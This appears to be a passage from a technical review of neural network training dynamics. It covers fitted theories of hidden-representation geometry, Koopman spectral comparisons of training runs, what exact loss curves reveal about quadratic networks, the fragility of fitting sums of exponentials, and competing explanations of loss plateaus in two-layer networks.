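The training loss is an exponentially decaying term for the midpoint plus $\tfrac14\left(w+\tfrac12(Y-q)\right)$. The hidden distance $r$ does not appear, which creates an ambiguity like the one between $a$ and $b$ in the decay example. Doubling every hidden distance (so $r$ grows fourfold), dividing $\tau_h$ by four and multiplying $\tau_y$ by four leaves $q$, $w$ and the loss unchanged. At best, the outputs determine only the product $\tau_h\tau_y$.

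The hidden activations supply the rest. For small initial weights, the final squared hidden distance is

$$r_\infty = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\,\|\Delta x\|\,\|\Delta y\|,$$

which depends on the ratio of the two constants. For large initial weights, the final distance depends mainly on the random starting weights and the distance between the inputs. Van Rossem and Saxe identify these two cases with the rich and lazy regimes.

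When inputs and outputs are single numbers, as in the main experiments, the theory reduces to a case that the linear-network solution already covers. The alignment adds no information because $w=\Delta\hat y(\Delta\hat y-\Delta y)$. The ratio $u=\Delta\hat y/\Delta x$ obeys the equation for two unbalanced layers, $\tau\,du/dt=\sqrt{c^2+4u^2}\,(s-u)$, with $s=\Delta y/\Delta x$ and $\tau=2\sqrt{\tau_h\tau_y}/X$.

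### How well the equations fit

In those experiments, the inputs were $-1$ and $-0.5$ and the targets were 0.6 and 1.6. The default network had 20 fully connected layers of 500 units, with leaky ReLU, a nonlinearity that passes positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Van Rossem and Saxe recorded $r$, $q$ and $w$ at the layer halfway through the network. They chose $\tau_h$ and $\tau_y$ to minimise the total squared error over all three curves. With these values, the theory matched the curves closely.

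The equation also matched variants with convolutions, connections that skip layers, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), only 50 units per layer, or only two hidden layers. It still matched when leaky ReLU was replaced by ReLU, ELU, tanh, swish or no nonlinearity. The researchers fitted the constants separately for each network. They also chose each network's initial weight scale and learning rate so that it would learn in the rich regime and its loss would fall smoothly. The fits therefore show only that these networks can behave alike when the settings are chosen separately for each one.

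The match was looser on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network with four hidden layers on the whole dataset and followed a randomly chosen 0 and a randomly chosen 1. The curves resembled the theory only qualitatively, and pairs of more similar digits fitted slightly worse. The researchers also compared predicted and measured final distances among 100 digits, after adjusting the predictions to reduce geometric contradictions between pairs. The correlation was 0.70 overall, but 0.51 when they left out pairs showing the same digit.

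The theory fails at very large initial weights, because the hidden activations then start too far apart for the linear approximation. In the default network it described moderately large weights well, including the change from a plateau to immediate exponential decay, but it failed when the researchers raised the scale of the initial weights from 1.3 to 1.4 times the standard value. Such a small increase matters because it compounds over 20 layers. The theory was also inaccurate in the first half of the network, where the activations had not yet drawn close together. It fitted poorly when the researchers trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, although it still predicted the final hidden distances well.

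### The altered equations

Many simple systems with two free constants might fit curves this smooth. To check this, van Rossem and Saxe altered their equations in four ways and fitted each version to the default network by the same procedure.

| Version of the equations | Squared fit error |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 |
| Extra factor of two in the equation for $q$ | 15.35 |
| $w^2$ instead of $w$ in the equation for $r$ | 16.61 |
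| One minus sign removed from the equation for $w$ | 2.99 |
| One term deleted | 5.64 |

This shows that not every set of three equations of roughly this form fits equally well. But the altered versions were weak alternatives. In this task the hidden activations have to move apart, and with $w^2$ in the first equation they can only move together, for any positive $\tau_h$. The other three changes conflict with the definitions of the variables. When outputs are single numbers, those definitions imply that $(q-w)^2=qY$ at every moment in every network, whatever its mechanism. The original equations preserve this identity, and the three changes break it. A harder test would use an alternative that is consistent with the definitions, such as one in which the effective learning rates grow with $D_h$ and $D_y$.

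No comparison of this kind can rule out systems with the same solutions. The original equations keep the quantity $q/r-\tau_h r/(\tau_y X)$ constant, and van Rossem and Saxe use this to eliminate $q$ and rewrite the theory with two variables. From the same starting values, the two-variable version gives the same curves and so the same error of 0.92. A real two-layer linear network would also give the same curves and error if its starting weights and the learning rate for each layer were chosen suitably.

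### Shared behaviour hides the architecture

Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour common to many networks should depend mainly on what those networks share, and should therefore be simpler to describe than any one of them. The fits support this view, since smooth maps and small initial weights seem to be enough to produce these curves, at least for two isolated examples. For the same reason, one cannot tell from the curves alone whether they came from a convolutional, tanh or linear network.

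The fitted constants don't help much, because they also depend on the learning rate and on where the researcher splits the network into encoder and decoder. In the later layers of the default network, moving the split towards the output raised the encoder's effective learning rate and lowered the decoder's.

A slightly richer task can reveal differences between architectures. In the XOR task, the target is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, so the four examples form two pairs with equal targets. The theory predicts that small initial weights make the hidden activations of each pair merge. Using constants fitted to the two-point data, van Rossem and Saxe correctly predicted the hidden distances in the 20-layer network at several weight scales. This is good evidence for the theory in deep networks, because the constants came from a different task. A network with a single hidden layer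 merged only one of the pairs, which shows that the theory needs a sufficiently flexible network.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) later adapted the theory to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a hidden state. The networks had to report whether the number of ones so far was odd. The theory predicts that two hidden states can merge only if they require the same outputs after every possible continuation, and all 103,460 merged pairs met this condition. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because merging states that require different outputs would cause errors on the training data. The theory's prediction that states merge only after long enough sequences is more informative, and van Rossem and Saxe observed this too.

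### Comparing training runs through their Koopman spectra

Redman and colleagues compare training runs without fitting an equation to each one. To make their standard of equivalence precise, they treat a training step as a map $T$ from the current weights to the next ones. Two maps $T_1$ and $T_2$ are topologically conjugate if there is a continuous change of variables $g$, with a continuous inverse, such that

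$$g(T_1(x)) = T_2(g(x)).$$

In other words, taking a step and then changing variables gives the same result as changing variables and then taking a step. Searching through every possible $g$ is impractical, so the researchers compare eigenvalues instead.

These eigenvalues belong to the Koopman operator $U$, which gives the value of any measured quantity $f$ after one step: $Uf(x)=f(T(x))$. The operator is linear even when $T$ is not. If a quantity has eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies it by $\lambda$. For example, if each step halves a weight $x$, then $x$ has eigenvalue 1/2 and $x^2$ has eigenvalue 1/4. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the network's function, so it is useful that the eigenvalues don't change either.

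The method relies on a theorem that Redman and colleagues take from *Spectrum of the Koopman Operator, Spectral Expansions in Functional Spaces* (2017), by their co-author Igor Mezić. If two processes each settle to a stable resting point, they are conjugate exactly when their Koopman eigenvalues match. Strictly, the change of variables between them must be smooth in both directions. For example, setting $y=x^3$ turns halving into division by eight, which has different eigenvalues. This change of variables doesn't meet the requirement because its inverse has infinite slope at zero.

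To estimate a network's eigenvalues, the researchers trained it from one set of initial weights and from nine slightly perturbed copies. They recorded the last layer's weights, added time-delayed copies, and found the matrix that best mapped each snapshot to the next. They then measured how far one network's eigenvalues would have to move to match another's. As a control, they randomly swapped matched eigenvalues between the two sets and calculated the percentage of swaps that left the sets at least as far apart as the originals. A low percentage suggests that the dynamics differ.

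The figure was 25% for the equivalent pair, online mirror descent and online gradient descent, and 0% when either method was compared with bisection, a search method that repeatedly halves an interval. The results for network width were less clear, at 55% for 5 units against 40 and 81% for 10 against 40. By this control, even the difference between 5 and 40 units was not significant.

They also compared two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-20, during the first epoch (one pass through the training data). Both networks changed most at the beginning, and their dynamics became steadier after about 700 steps. But their eigenvalues differed, with control figures of at most 4% in each of the first four 100-step windows. Redman and colleagues conclude that the exact dynamics depend on the architecture. However, LeNet was trained on handwritten digits and ResNet-20 on colour photographs, so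 the data could also explain the difference.

The last comparison was of grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after training accuracy is nearly perfect. Transformers learning modular addition (addition that keeps only the remainder) grokked under ordinary training but not when the researchers held the weight norm fixed. Over the first 100 steps, the test losses were almost the same but the eigenvalues differed. Ordinary training had a pair with magnitude above 1, which indicates growing oscillations, while the constrained runs had a pair with magnitude 1. Early dynamics can therefore differ even when the losses are similar, but this doesn't show that the difference causes grokking, because the constraint changes the updates directly. Growing oscillations also don't fit the theorem's assumption that training is settling to a stable point.

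That assumption is essential. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) describe two systems that have equivalent Koopman operators but are not conjugate. Both shift endless random sequences by one place, but one uses two symbols and the other three. They therefore have different numbers of repeating sequences, so they cannot be conjugate. Neither system settles to a resting point, so the example does not contradict the theorem. For systems that do settle, Godara and colleagues warn that a finite approximation may not capture the quantities the theorem needs.

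A poor linear fit can also make the estimated eigenvalues misleading. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) applied a similar method to the probabilities that transformers gave to correct answers. The fit worsened around grokking transitions, and they advise against interpreting the eigenvalues then.

Networks can share the behaviour that van Rossem and Saxe found and still have different Koopman eigenvalues. Their theory allows each network its own effective learning rates, whereas in the Koopman comparison, networks that learn at different speeds are different. For example, gradient descent on the loss $x^2/2$ multiplies the weight $x$ by $1-\eta$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the eigenvalue is $1-\eta$. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the eigenvalue from 0.9 to 0.8, although both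 runs follow the same equation.

Conversely, conjugate processes can have different mechanisms. Under gradient flow, the balanced two-layer linear network and the one-weight model with the same logistic curve are conjugate, because the change of variables $u=a^2$ turns one into the other. Their mechanisms still differ, since the network has a second layer that can be frozen and the one-weight model does not.

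## What an exact loss curve identifies in a quadratic network

The loss curve of a deep linear network carries no information about which input directions the network learned first. It can carry much more information in a network whose hidden units square their inputs, where Yang proved that an exact loss curve can identify the network's starting point up to signs. Yang also proved that two training problems can share a detailed set of spectral summaries, of the kind theorists use to predict learning speeds, and still have different loss curves.

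### A network of squared units

Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The network adds up the squares, subtracts their average value and divides by $\sqrt2$. If the columns of $W$ hold the weights of the units, the output is

$$f(x) = \frac{x^\top M x - \operatorname{tr} M}{\sqrt2}, \qquad M = WW^\top,$$

where $\operatorname{tr} M$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The predictor matrix $M$ fixes the output for every input: $M_{11}$ sets the weight of $x_1^2$, and $M_{12}$ sets the weight of the product $x_1x_2$. The targets come from a teacher, a fixed function of the same form with a matrix $T$ in place of $M$. With a suitable choice of input coordinates, $T$ is diagonal, and its entries are its eigenvalues $s_1,\dots,s_d$, all positive.

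Suppose that the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers and that gradient flow uses the average over all possible inputs instead of a finite dataset. The loss is then $L=\tfrac12\|M-T\|^2$, half the sum of the squared entries of $M-T$, and the predictor matrix obeys an equation of its own:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = 2(TM+MT) - 4M^2.$$

With a single input, this is again the logistic equation, $dm/dt = 4m(s-m)$. With several inputs and a diagonal starting matrix, each diagonal entry follows its own logistic curve. Nonzero off-diagonal entries make the curves depend on one another.

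As in the linear network, rotating the hidden units changes the weights but not the curve, so at best the curve determines $M(0)$.

### Matrix entries as coefficients of exponentials

The equation for $M$ is nonlinear, but the inverse of $M$ obeys a linear equation. Yang uses the solution that follows from this, which was already in *Neural Quadratic Forms*:

$$M(t)^{-1} = T^{-1} + e^{-2Tt}\,C\,e^{-2Tt}, \qquad C = M(0)^{-1} - T^{-1}.$$

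The matrix $C$ measures how far the network starts from the teacher, and anyone who knows $T$ and $C$ can calculate $M(0)$. The exponentials on either side shrink the entry $C_{ij}$ by a factor $e^{-2(s_i+s_j)t}$. Late in training, the loss therefore expands into

$$L(t) = \sum_i \tfrac12 s_i^4C_{ii}^2\,e^{-8s_it} + \sum_{i<j} s_i^2s_j^2C_{ij}^2\,e^{-4(s_i+s_j)t} + \dots,$$

where the remaining terms contain three or more factors of $C$.

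Each term is an exponential whose rate identifies the coordinates it involves, provided no two combinations of coordinates have the same rate. Yang ensures this by assuming that the eigenvalues are rationally independent, meaning that no sum of integer multiples of them is zero unless every multiple is zero. The eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3 fail this condition. The term for the pair (1, 3) decays at rate $4(1+3)=16$, and so does the diagonal term for coordinate 2, so the curve determines only the sum of their coefficients. Yang notes that this collision breaks the proof but does not by itself show that recovery is impossible.

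An exact loss curve lets us recover the exponentials one at a time. The slowest one dominates at late times, which gives its rate and coefficient. Subtracting it reveals the next slowest, and the process repeats. The coefficients displayed above give the size of every entry of $C$. A later term, $-s_i^5C_{ii}^3e^{-12s_it}$, gives the sign of $C_{ii}$.

The signs of off-diagonal entries are harder to obtain because the loss never determines the sign of a single entry by itself. Among three coordinates, the term with rate $4(s_1+s_2+s_3)$ has a coefficient proportional to $C_{12}C_{23}C_{13}$, so the curve gives the sign of this product. If only four off-diagonal entries are nonzero and they link four coordinates in a loop, the first sign the curve gives is that of the product of all four. The loss can only determine the signs of products around loops. Reversing the sign of input $x_1$ reverses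 $C_{12}$ and $C_{13}$ but leaves the loss unchanged, because it changes neither the distribution of the Gaussian inputs nor the teacher, which contains only squares.

The theorem applies when the teacher is known and its eigenvalues are rationally independent. Two starting matrices then give the same loss curve if and only if reversing the signs of some coordinates turns one into the other. An exact record of the loss over any short time interval is enough to identify the starting matrix up to these sign reversals, because it determines the rest of the curve.

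### Rotations and unknown teachers

The result can fail when the teacher is the identity, $T=I$. Rotating $M(0)=\operatorname{diag}(2,3)$ by 45° gives a matrix with 2.5 in both diagonal positions and off-diagonal entries of size 0.5, so no reversal of signs relates the two matrices. Yet both loss curves start at 2.5 and agree at all times, because the rotation changes neither the teacher nor the distribution of the inputs.

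The two networks compute different functions. When both inputs equal 1, the first outputs 0 and the second about 0.71 (if its off-diagonal entries are positive), so a single recorded output would distinguish them. A less symmetric teacher would also distinguish them, since with $T=\operatorname{diag}(1,\sqrt2)$ the initial losses are about 1.76 and 1.96.

If the teacher is unknown, the curve can still determine the teacher's eigenvalues, the number of dimensions and the starting matrix, up to a joint rotation of the teacher and starting matrix. One of the two conditions Yang needs besides rational independence is that every diagonal entry $C_{ii}$ is nonzero, which holds for almost all starting matrices. The rates $8s_i$ and $12s_i$ then both occur in the curve, and Yang shows algebraically that only the values $4s_i$ can generate the full set of rates. Without this condition, a coordinate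 could start exactly at its target and have no link to the others. It would then contribute nothing to the loss, so nobody could detect it from the curve.

The other condition is that the units of time and loss are known. Otherwise, doubling $T$ and $M(0)$ together could go unnoticed, as with the normalised curves of linear networks.

### Recovery from six readings

The theorem needs only finitely many exact loss readings, not a continuous curve. When the teacher is known, $C$ has $d(d+1)/2$ unknown entries. Yang proves that this many readings, taken at any distinct times, distinguish almost every $C$ from nearby alternatives, provided the sums $s_i+s_j$ all differ. An unknown teacher raises the number of readings by $d$. Ruling out distant alternatives as well takes more readings. For a known teacher with rationally independent eigenvalues, $5^d$ always suffice (125 in three dimensions),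 though Yang does not claim that this is the smallest possible number.

Yang then tested the recovery numerically in three dimensions, with teacher eigenvalues $1$, $\sqrt7$ and $\sqrt{73}$ and six readings between $t=0.003$ and $t=1$. The condition number, which is the ratio of the readings' greatest to least sensitivity to changes in $C$, was $2.22\times10^7$. In the worst case, the recovery magnified an error in the readings about 400,000 times.

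Without added noise, the fit recovered $C$ almost perfectly. The relative error in the parameters was about 0.0009 with noise of standard deviation $10^{-10}$, 0.085 at $10^{-8}$, and 0.55 at $10^{-6}$. Each figure comes from a single run. All the runs used the same random direction of noise, and each search started within 2% of the true answer. They show how sensitive the recovery is to noise, but they provide little evidence about average accuracy and none about whether a search from a poor starting guess would succeed. For an unknown teacher, with nine readings and a slightly different $C$, the condition number was $4.81\times10^8$, and Yang did not attempt a fit.

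The loss in this example starts at about 0.42, so noise of $10^{-6}$ is between two and three millionths of the initial loss. Estimating the initial loss that precisely would take more than a trillion randomly drawn inputs. A researcher could instead calculate the exact loss from $M$ and $T$, but would then already have the matrix they were trying to infer from the curve.

Finite step size also matters at this precision. In a separate example with eight inputs and an initial loss of about 2,427, Yang found that the loss under gradient descent with steps of $10^{-4}$ differed from the loss under gradient flow by up to 0.0099, or about four millionths of the initial loss. Anyone fitting the gradient-flow formula to a real run would have to correct for this difference.

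### Why sums of exponentials are hard to separate

Much of this fragility is an old problem in curve fitting. The classic example comes from Cornelius Lanczos's *Applied Analysis* (1956) and uses the function

$$0.0951e^{-t} + 0.8607e^{-3t} + 1.5576e^{-5t}.$$

Lanczos took 24 values at intervals of 0.05, rounded them to two decimal places and tried to recover the formula. He got two exponentials instead of three, with rates of 1.58 and 4.45.

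Varah (1982), in *On Fitting Exponentials by Nonlinear Least Squares*, used 33 more widely spaced values of the same function. The best fit with two exponentials had rates of 1.52 and 4.47 and a typical error of about 0.0015, on a curve that starts at 2.51. The data determined even these two rates only loosely. If each value could be wrong by 0.001, rates of 1.27 and 4.33 were also acceptable, and so were 1.8 and 4.6. Varah considered numerical results with three or more exponentials almost certainly meaningless.

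Knowing the correct number of terms does not guarantee accurate coefficients. NIST, the US standards agency, still uses Lanczos's function to test fitting software. In *Lanczos3*, a version with data accurate to five digits, the best three-term fit gives a first coefficient of 0.0868, while the true value is 0.0951.

A known teacher makes Yang's problem easier in one respect, because the rates are known and only the coefficients are missing. But a bound that Katz, Batenkov and Giordano (2025) discuss in *Separation-free exponential fitting with structured noise* shows that errors can still grow enormously. Suppose the readings are equally spaced, and let $\phi_i$ be the factor by which the $i$-th exponential shrinks between one reading and the next. Solving for the coefficients from as many readings as there are terms can magnify errors by up to

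$$\max_i\prod_{j\ne i}\frac{1+\phi_j}{|\phi_i-\phi_j|}.$$

Similar rates make the denominators small, and each additional exponential adds another factor. For Lanczos's rates and spacing, the value is about 470. Rounding errors of 0.005 in three successive readings could therefore shift a coefficient by more than 2, more than any of the true coefficients. Using all 24 readings would reduce the error, but the exponentials would remain almost interchangeable.

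*Stabilization of parameter estimates from multiexponential decay through extension into higher dimensions* points out that parameters are even harder to estimate when the components have very different sizes. Yang's three-dimensional example also has this difficulty, since a single entry of $M-T$ supplies about 97% of the initial loss and the other entries have to be estimated from the remaining 3% or so.

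The instability also depends on the kind of noise. Katz and colleagues prove that it disappears in a class of diffusion problems when the error is a small sum of faster exponentials from the same system. The slower rates can then be recovered with extreme accuracy. Random error in a measured loss does not have this structure.

### Two input distributions with almost the same loss

For the result in the opposite direction, Yang compares two input distributions that are not quite Gaussian. Any one or two inputs, taken alone, have exactly the Gaussian distribution, but among three inputs, the correlation between two of them, $x_j$ and $x_k$, can depend slightly on the size of the third, an auxiliary input. This effect has strength $\varepsilon$ and can be positive or negative for each pair. The affected pairs form two loops of $r$ pairs each that share one input. In one distribution, the signs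 multiply to $+1$ around the first loop and $-1$ around the second. In the other, the two products are swapped.

For any input distribution, a linear operator converts the error $M-T$ into the gradient with respect to $M$. The operators for Yang's two distributions have the same eigenvalues, and the teacher and the initial error, both diagonal, are spread over those eigenvalues in the same way. If gradient descent acted directly on $M$, the two loss curves would be identical. But it acts on $W$, so the equation for $M$ multiplies the gradient by $M$, and the eigenvalues and the spread over them do not determine these matrix products. For some teachers, the loss curves differ.

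The curves differ very little. Reversing the sign of an input cannot change the loss here either, so the signs affect the loss only through their products around complete loops, and each pair in a loop contributes a factor of $\varepsilon$. The gap between the curves is therefore of order $\varepsilon^r$ throughout training. With $r=3$ and $\varepsilon\approx0.28$, the largest gap for Yang's first teacher was $4\times10^{-7}$. Yang then searched 108 others and found one with a gap of 0.18, where the initial loss was the 2,427 mentioned above. Later in that run, the gap reached 4.4% of the remaining loss.

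Suppose an experimenter knows the teacher and both distributions and only wants to find out which distribution a network is training on. Each reading of the loss contains independent Gaussian noise. Detecting a gap of size $g$ takes a number of readings proportional to $1/g^2$, so the experimenter needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2r}$ readings. Optimizing the reading times does not improve the exponent.

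Yang's alternative is to start new networks with slightly different initial strengths for the inputs and take a noisy reading of one component of the initial gradient. This takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ readings, regardless of the length of the loops. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and constants ignored, that is 100 gradient readings, compared with a million loss readings for $r=3$ and ten billion for $r=5$.

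The gradient does better because its off-diagonal entries depend on the sign of each pair separately, and this dependence carries one factor of $\varepsilon$ instead of $r$ factors. At the original starting point, the auxiliary inputs' contributions to these entries cancel, but changing the initial strengths stops them from cancelling.

The comparison changes both the starting point and the quantity measured, and Yang's equations imply that changing the quantity matters more. The loss measured from the altered starting points would still depend only on complete loops, but the gradient measured in the original run would show an effect of order $\varepsilon$ once training was under way, because the cancellation holds only at the start.

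Yang shows that an experimenter with access to the inputs can distinguish the two distributions without training anything, by averaging a suitable product of input values over on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples. The much larger count applies only when the experimenter sees nothing but noisy losses.

Both counts also assume that the two candidate distributions are known in advance, and neither method would discover an unknown pattern of loops. The constants in the counts depend on the teacher, the starting point, the loops and the noise in each kind of reading, so the actual ratio at a particular $\varepsilon$ could be far from 10,000. Yang's theorems apply to a specified quadratic network trained by exact gradients on constructed input distributions. They don't cover natural data or ordinary deep networks.

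## Rival theories of loss plateaus in two-layer networks

The loss curve of a network with one hidden layer of nonlinear units often stays flat for a long time, falls quickly and then levels off again. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, review three explanations for these plateaus and conclude that they "do not agree on the basic mechanism". In the first, training slows down near saddles, points where the gradient vanishes although the loss can still fall in some direction. In the second and third, the network learns different parts of the task at very different speeds. These speeds come from the singular values of the data in linear networks (the second explanation) and from the eigenvalues of a fixed kernel in lazy networks (the third). Berthier and colleagues add a fourth, in which the two layers learn at different speeds.

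### Two hidden units that stay alike

In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla analysed a student network that adds up the outputs of its hidden units without weighting them, so training changes only the input weights. A teacher network of the same kind supplies the targets, and the student trains on each random example once. When the number of inputs $N$ is large, the test loss depends only on overlaps, the dot products between the units' weight vectors. The overlaps obey a closed set of differential equations in the time $\alpha$, the number of examples divided by $N$.

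One example has two student units and two teacher units, and the teacher units' weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. When the student units start from small random weights, both move towards an overlap of $R^*=1/\sqrt6\approx0.41$ with each teacher unit. The gradient vanishes there, and the loss stays at about 0.0116.

Now suppose that the units differ slightly. The first has overlap $R^*+r$ with the first teacher unit and $R^*-r$ with the second, and the other student unit has the reverse. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and $K$ units in each network, Saad and Solla's equations give

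$$\frac{dr}{d\alpha} = \frac{\eta}{\tau_K}\,r, \qquad \tau_K = \frac{\pi}{2K}(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

The difference therefore grows exponentially, and the plateau ends when $r$ is no longer small. Starting from $r_0$, this takes about

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\tau_K}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{r_0}.$$

For two units, $\tau_K\approx15.2$. With $\eta=0.1$, the plateau lasts for about 700 examples per input if $r_0=0.01$, and about 4,200 if $r_0=10^{-12}$. The loss changes only in proportion to $r^2$, so it stays nearly flat as $r$ grows while $r$ is small.

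Random weight vectors with $N$ inputs have overlaps of about $1/\sqrt N$, so the plateau lengthens only logarithmically with $N$. In their simulations of three units, Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps from below $10^{-12}$, which a random start would typically produce only with about $10^{24}$ inputs. Their plateaus are therefore longer than an ordinary start would give. The theory still predicts, with no fitted constants, that the plateau's duration is inversely proportional to $\eta$, as they observed, and that the loss for three units levels off at 0.0203 when $\eta$ is small.

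### Flat regions from duplicated units

*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) showed that similar saddles exist for almost any target and loss function. If we copy one hidden unit of a network whose gradient is zero, and split the unit's output weight $v$ into $\lambda v$ and $(1-\lambda)v$ between the two copies, the network's function does not change and the gradient is still zero for every $\lambda$. A critical point of the smaller network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the larger one.

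The value of $\lambda$ affects whether training can leave this line. If the input weights of the two copies move apart by a small vector $\delta$ while their weighted average stays fixed, the loss changes by

$$\tfrac12\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\delta^\top A\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $A$ depends on the remaining errors and the curvature of the unit's activation function. Suppose that the original point was a local minimum and $\delta^\top A\delta$ is positive for every nonzero $\delta$. The points with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 are then local minima, and the points outside that range are saddles. If $A$ has both positive and negative directions, every point on the line is a saddle.

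Fukumizu and Amari suggested that a network could get caught on the stretch of local minima and wander along it, driven by the noise from training on one example at a time, until it reached the saddles and escaped. Without noise, the network would stay on the minima forever, whereas the exponential growth in the two-unit example would still separate the units. Repeating the run with much larger batches could therefore distinguish the two mechanisms.

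In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) extended the classification to any number of copies. Splitting a unit at a non-degenerate local minimum gives either a mixture of minima and saddles or only saddles, while splitting one at a saddle always gives saddles. Widening a network in this way therefore tends to turn local minima into saddles, which training can escape.

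Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often training ends on the attracting stretches, using networks of one to five hidden units on a regression task with two inputs. In networks without biases, 10–30% of runs ended on one. Adding biases removed almost all of these stretches. A bias adds a dimension to $A$, which makes it less likely that all directions have the same sign. In *The role of biases in on-line learning of two-layer networks* (West and Saad, 1998), trainable biases also almost eliminated the symmetric plateau of a committee network, provided the task itself had non-degenerate biases. Both kinds of plateau may therefore be more common in simplified models than in ordinary networks.

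Martinelli and colleagues also found channels that run alongside the lines of saddles. In a channel, the input weights of two units become equal while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the network appears to have reached a flat minimum. Networks with biases and standard random initialization often ended up in these channels, especially when the target function was rough. A flat loss curve can therefore occur before a sudden drop, at a local minimum, or in a channel, where no sudden drop follows. Continued growth in the output weights is the sign of a channel.

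Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, studied two tanh units learning from noisy data a function that one unit could represent. They conjectured that training passes a sequence of saddles, slowing first at a plateau and again near the true function, before it settles on a solution that fits the noise. They proved that for almost every draw of the noise, training cannot stop exactly at the true function. If the conjecture is right, a late drop in training loss may be overfitting, so a researcher would need the test loss to interpret it. Maleknia and Sato also note that two identical units receive the same updates and never separate.

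### Separate learning rates in linear and lazy networks

In a deep linear network, the plateaus come from modes with different singular values. A mode reaches half its strength after a time $(\tau/2s)\ln(s/u(0)-1)$. This has the same form as the result for two similar units: the logarithm of a small starting value's inverse, divided by a growth rate. The forms match because the linear network also starts near a saddle. When both layer strengths are small, $\tau\,da/dt\approx sb$ and $\tau\,db/dt\approx sa$, so $a+b$ grows exponentially at rate $s/\tau$. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists results on linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear networks, including the one by Berthier and colleagues, as cases of the same saddle-to-saddle behaviour. It is still an open problem whether deeper nonlinear networks behave this way throughout training.

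Berthier and colleagues point out that the linear explanation needs several outputs, because with one output the input-output correlation matrix has only one nonzero singular value. This restriction applies to whitened inputs. When the inputs have unequal variances, a single-output linear network can learn at many different rates, as in the networks Watanabe and colleagues studied.

In the lazy regime, the hidden features hardly change, so a fixed kernel, which measures the similarity between examples, governs learning. The error along each eigenvector of the kernel decays independently:

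$$L(t) = \tfrac12\sum_k c_k^2e^{-2\lambda_kt},$$

where $c_k$ is the initial error along eigenvector $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue. With $d$ random inputs that have no special structure, the eigenvalues fall into widely separated groups, and a polynomial component of degree $l$ takes a time of order $d^l$ to learn. For $d=100$, ignoring constants, the linear, quadratic and cubic parts take 100, 10,000 and a million units of time.

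These steps look like plateaus and drops only when time is plotted on a logarithmic axis. If training by gradient flow on squared error gives a loss that stays flat and then falls faster on an ordinary time axis, the network cannot be lazy, for the same reason it cannot be a one-layer linear network.

### Two layers that learn at different speeds

To get plateaus in a wide nonlinear network outside the lazy regime, Berthier and colleagues trained

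$$f(x) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(u_i\cdot x)$$

on a target $\varphi(u_*\cdot x)$ that depends on a single direction $u_*$ of Gaussian inputs. The vectors $u_i$ and $u_*$ have length 1. The output weights $a_i$ have a learning rate $1/\varepsilon$ times that of the input weights, where $\varepsilon$ is small. With many inputs and many hidden units, the loss depends only on the output weights and on each unit's alignment with the target direction, $s_i=u_i\cdot u_*$.

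The loss separates if we expand $\varphi$ and $\sigma$ in Hermite polynomials, a family with one polynomial of each degree that is orthogonal for Gaussian inputs. Writing $\varphi_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for the coefficients,

$$L = \frac12\sum_{k\ge0}\Bigl(\varphi_k - \frac{\sigma_k}{m}\sum_i a_is_i^k\Bigr)^2.$$

All the alignments start near zero, so at first the network can fit only the constant term. As they grow, $s_i^k$ remains much smaller for high $k$ than for low $k$, and the network learns the degrees in order. Learning the constant takes time of about $\varepsilon$, and learning the linear part takes about $\varepsilon^{1/2}\ln(1/\varepsilon)/(4|\sigma_1\varphi_1|)$. For degree $l\ge2$, the loss drops at time of about $\varepsilon^{1/(2l)}$, and the drop lasts about $\varepsilon^{1/(l+1)}$.

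While the network waits to learn the linear part, the differences between its hidden units obey

$$\varepsilon\frac{da}{dt} = \sigma_1\varphi_1s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = \sigma_1\varphi_1a,$$

where $a$ and $s$ now stand for a unit's deviations from the average. These deviations grow exponentially at rate $|\sigma_1\varphi_1|/\sqrt\varepsilon$. If every output weight starts at the same value, there are no deviations to amplify. So this explanation also relies on small differences between hidden units, like Saad and Solla's.

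The fraction of the linear part that the network has learned is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1+Ce^{-2|\sigma_1\varphi_1|t/\sqrt\varepsilon}},$$

where $C$ depends on $\varepsilon$, the first coefficients and the initial spread of the output weights. This is the logistic curve of a balanced two-layer linear network. That drop in the loss therefore has the same shape in the two cases, although one network is nonlinear and has many hidden units learning a single direction.

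Berthier and colleagues simulated the reduced equations for ten ReLU units and a target with coefficients $1$, $-1$ and $-\tfrac23$. The remaining loss is $\tfrac12(1+\tfrac49)\approx0.72$ after the network learns the constant part and 0.22 after it learns the linear part. The phases were well separated at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ but less so at $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-3}$, ignoring constant factors, the quadratic drop comes at a time of about 0.18 and lasts about 0.10, leaving little time for a plateau. At $\varepsilon=1$, where the layers learn at equal speeds, the formulas predict no separation.

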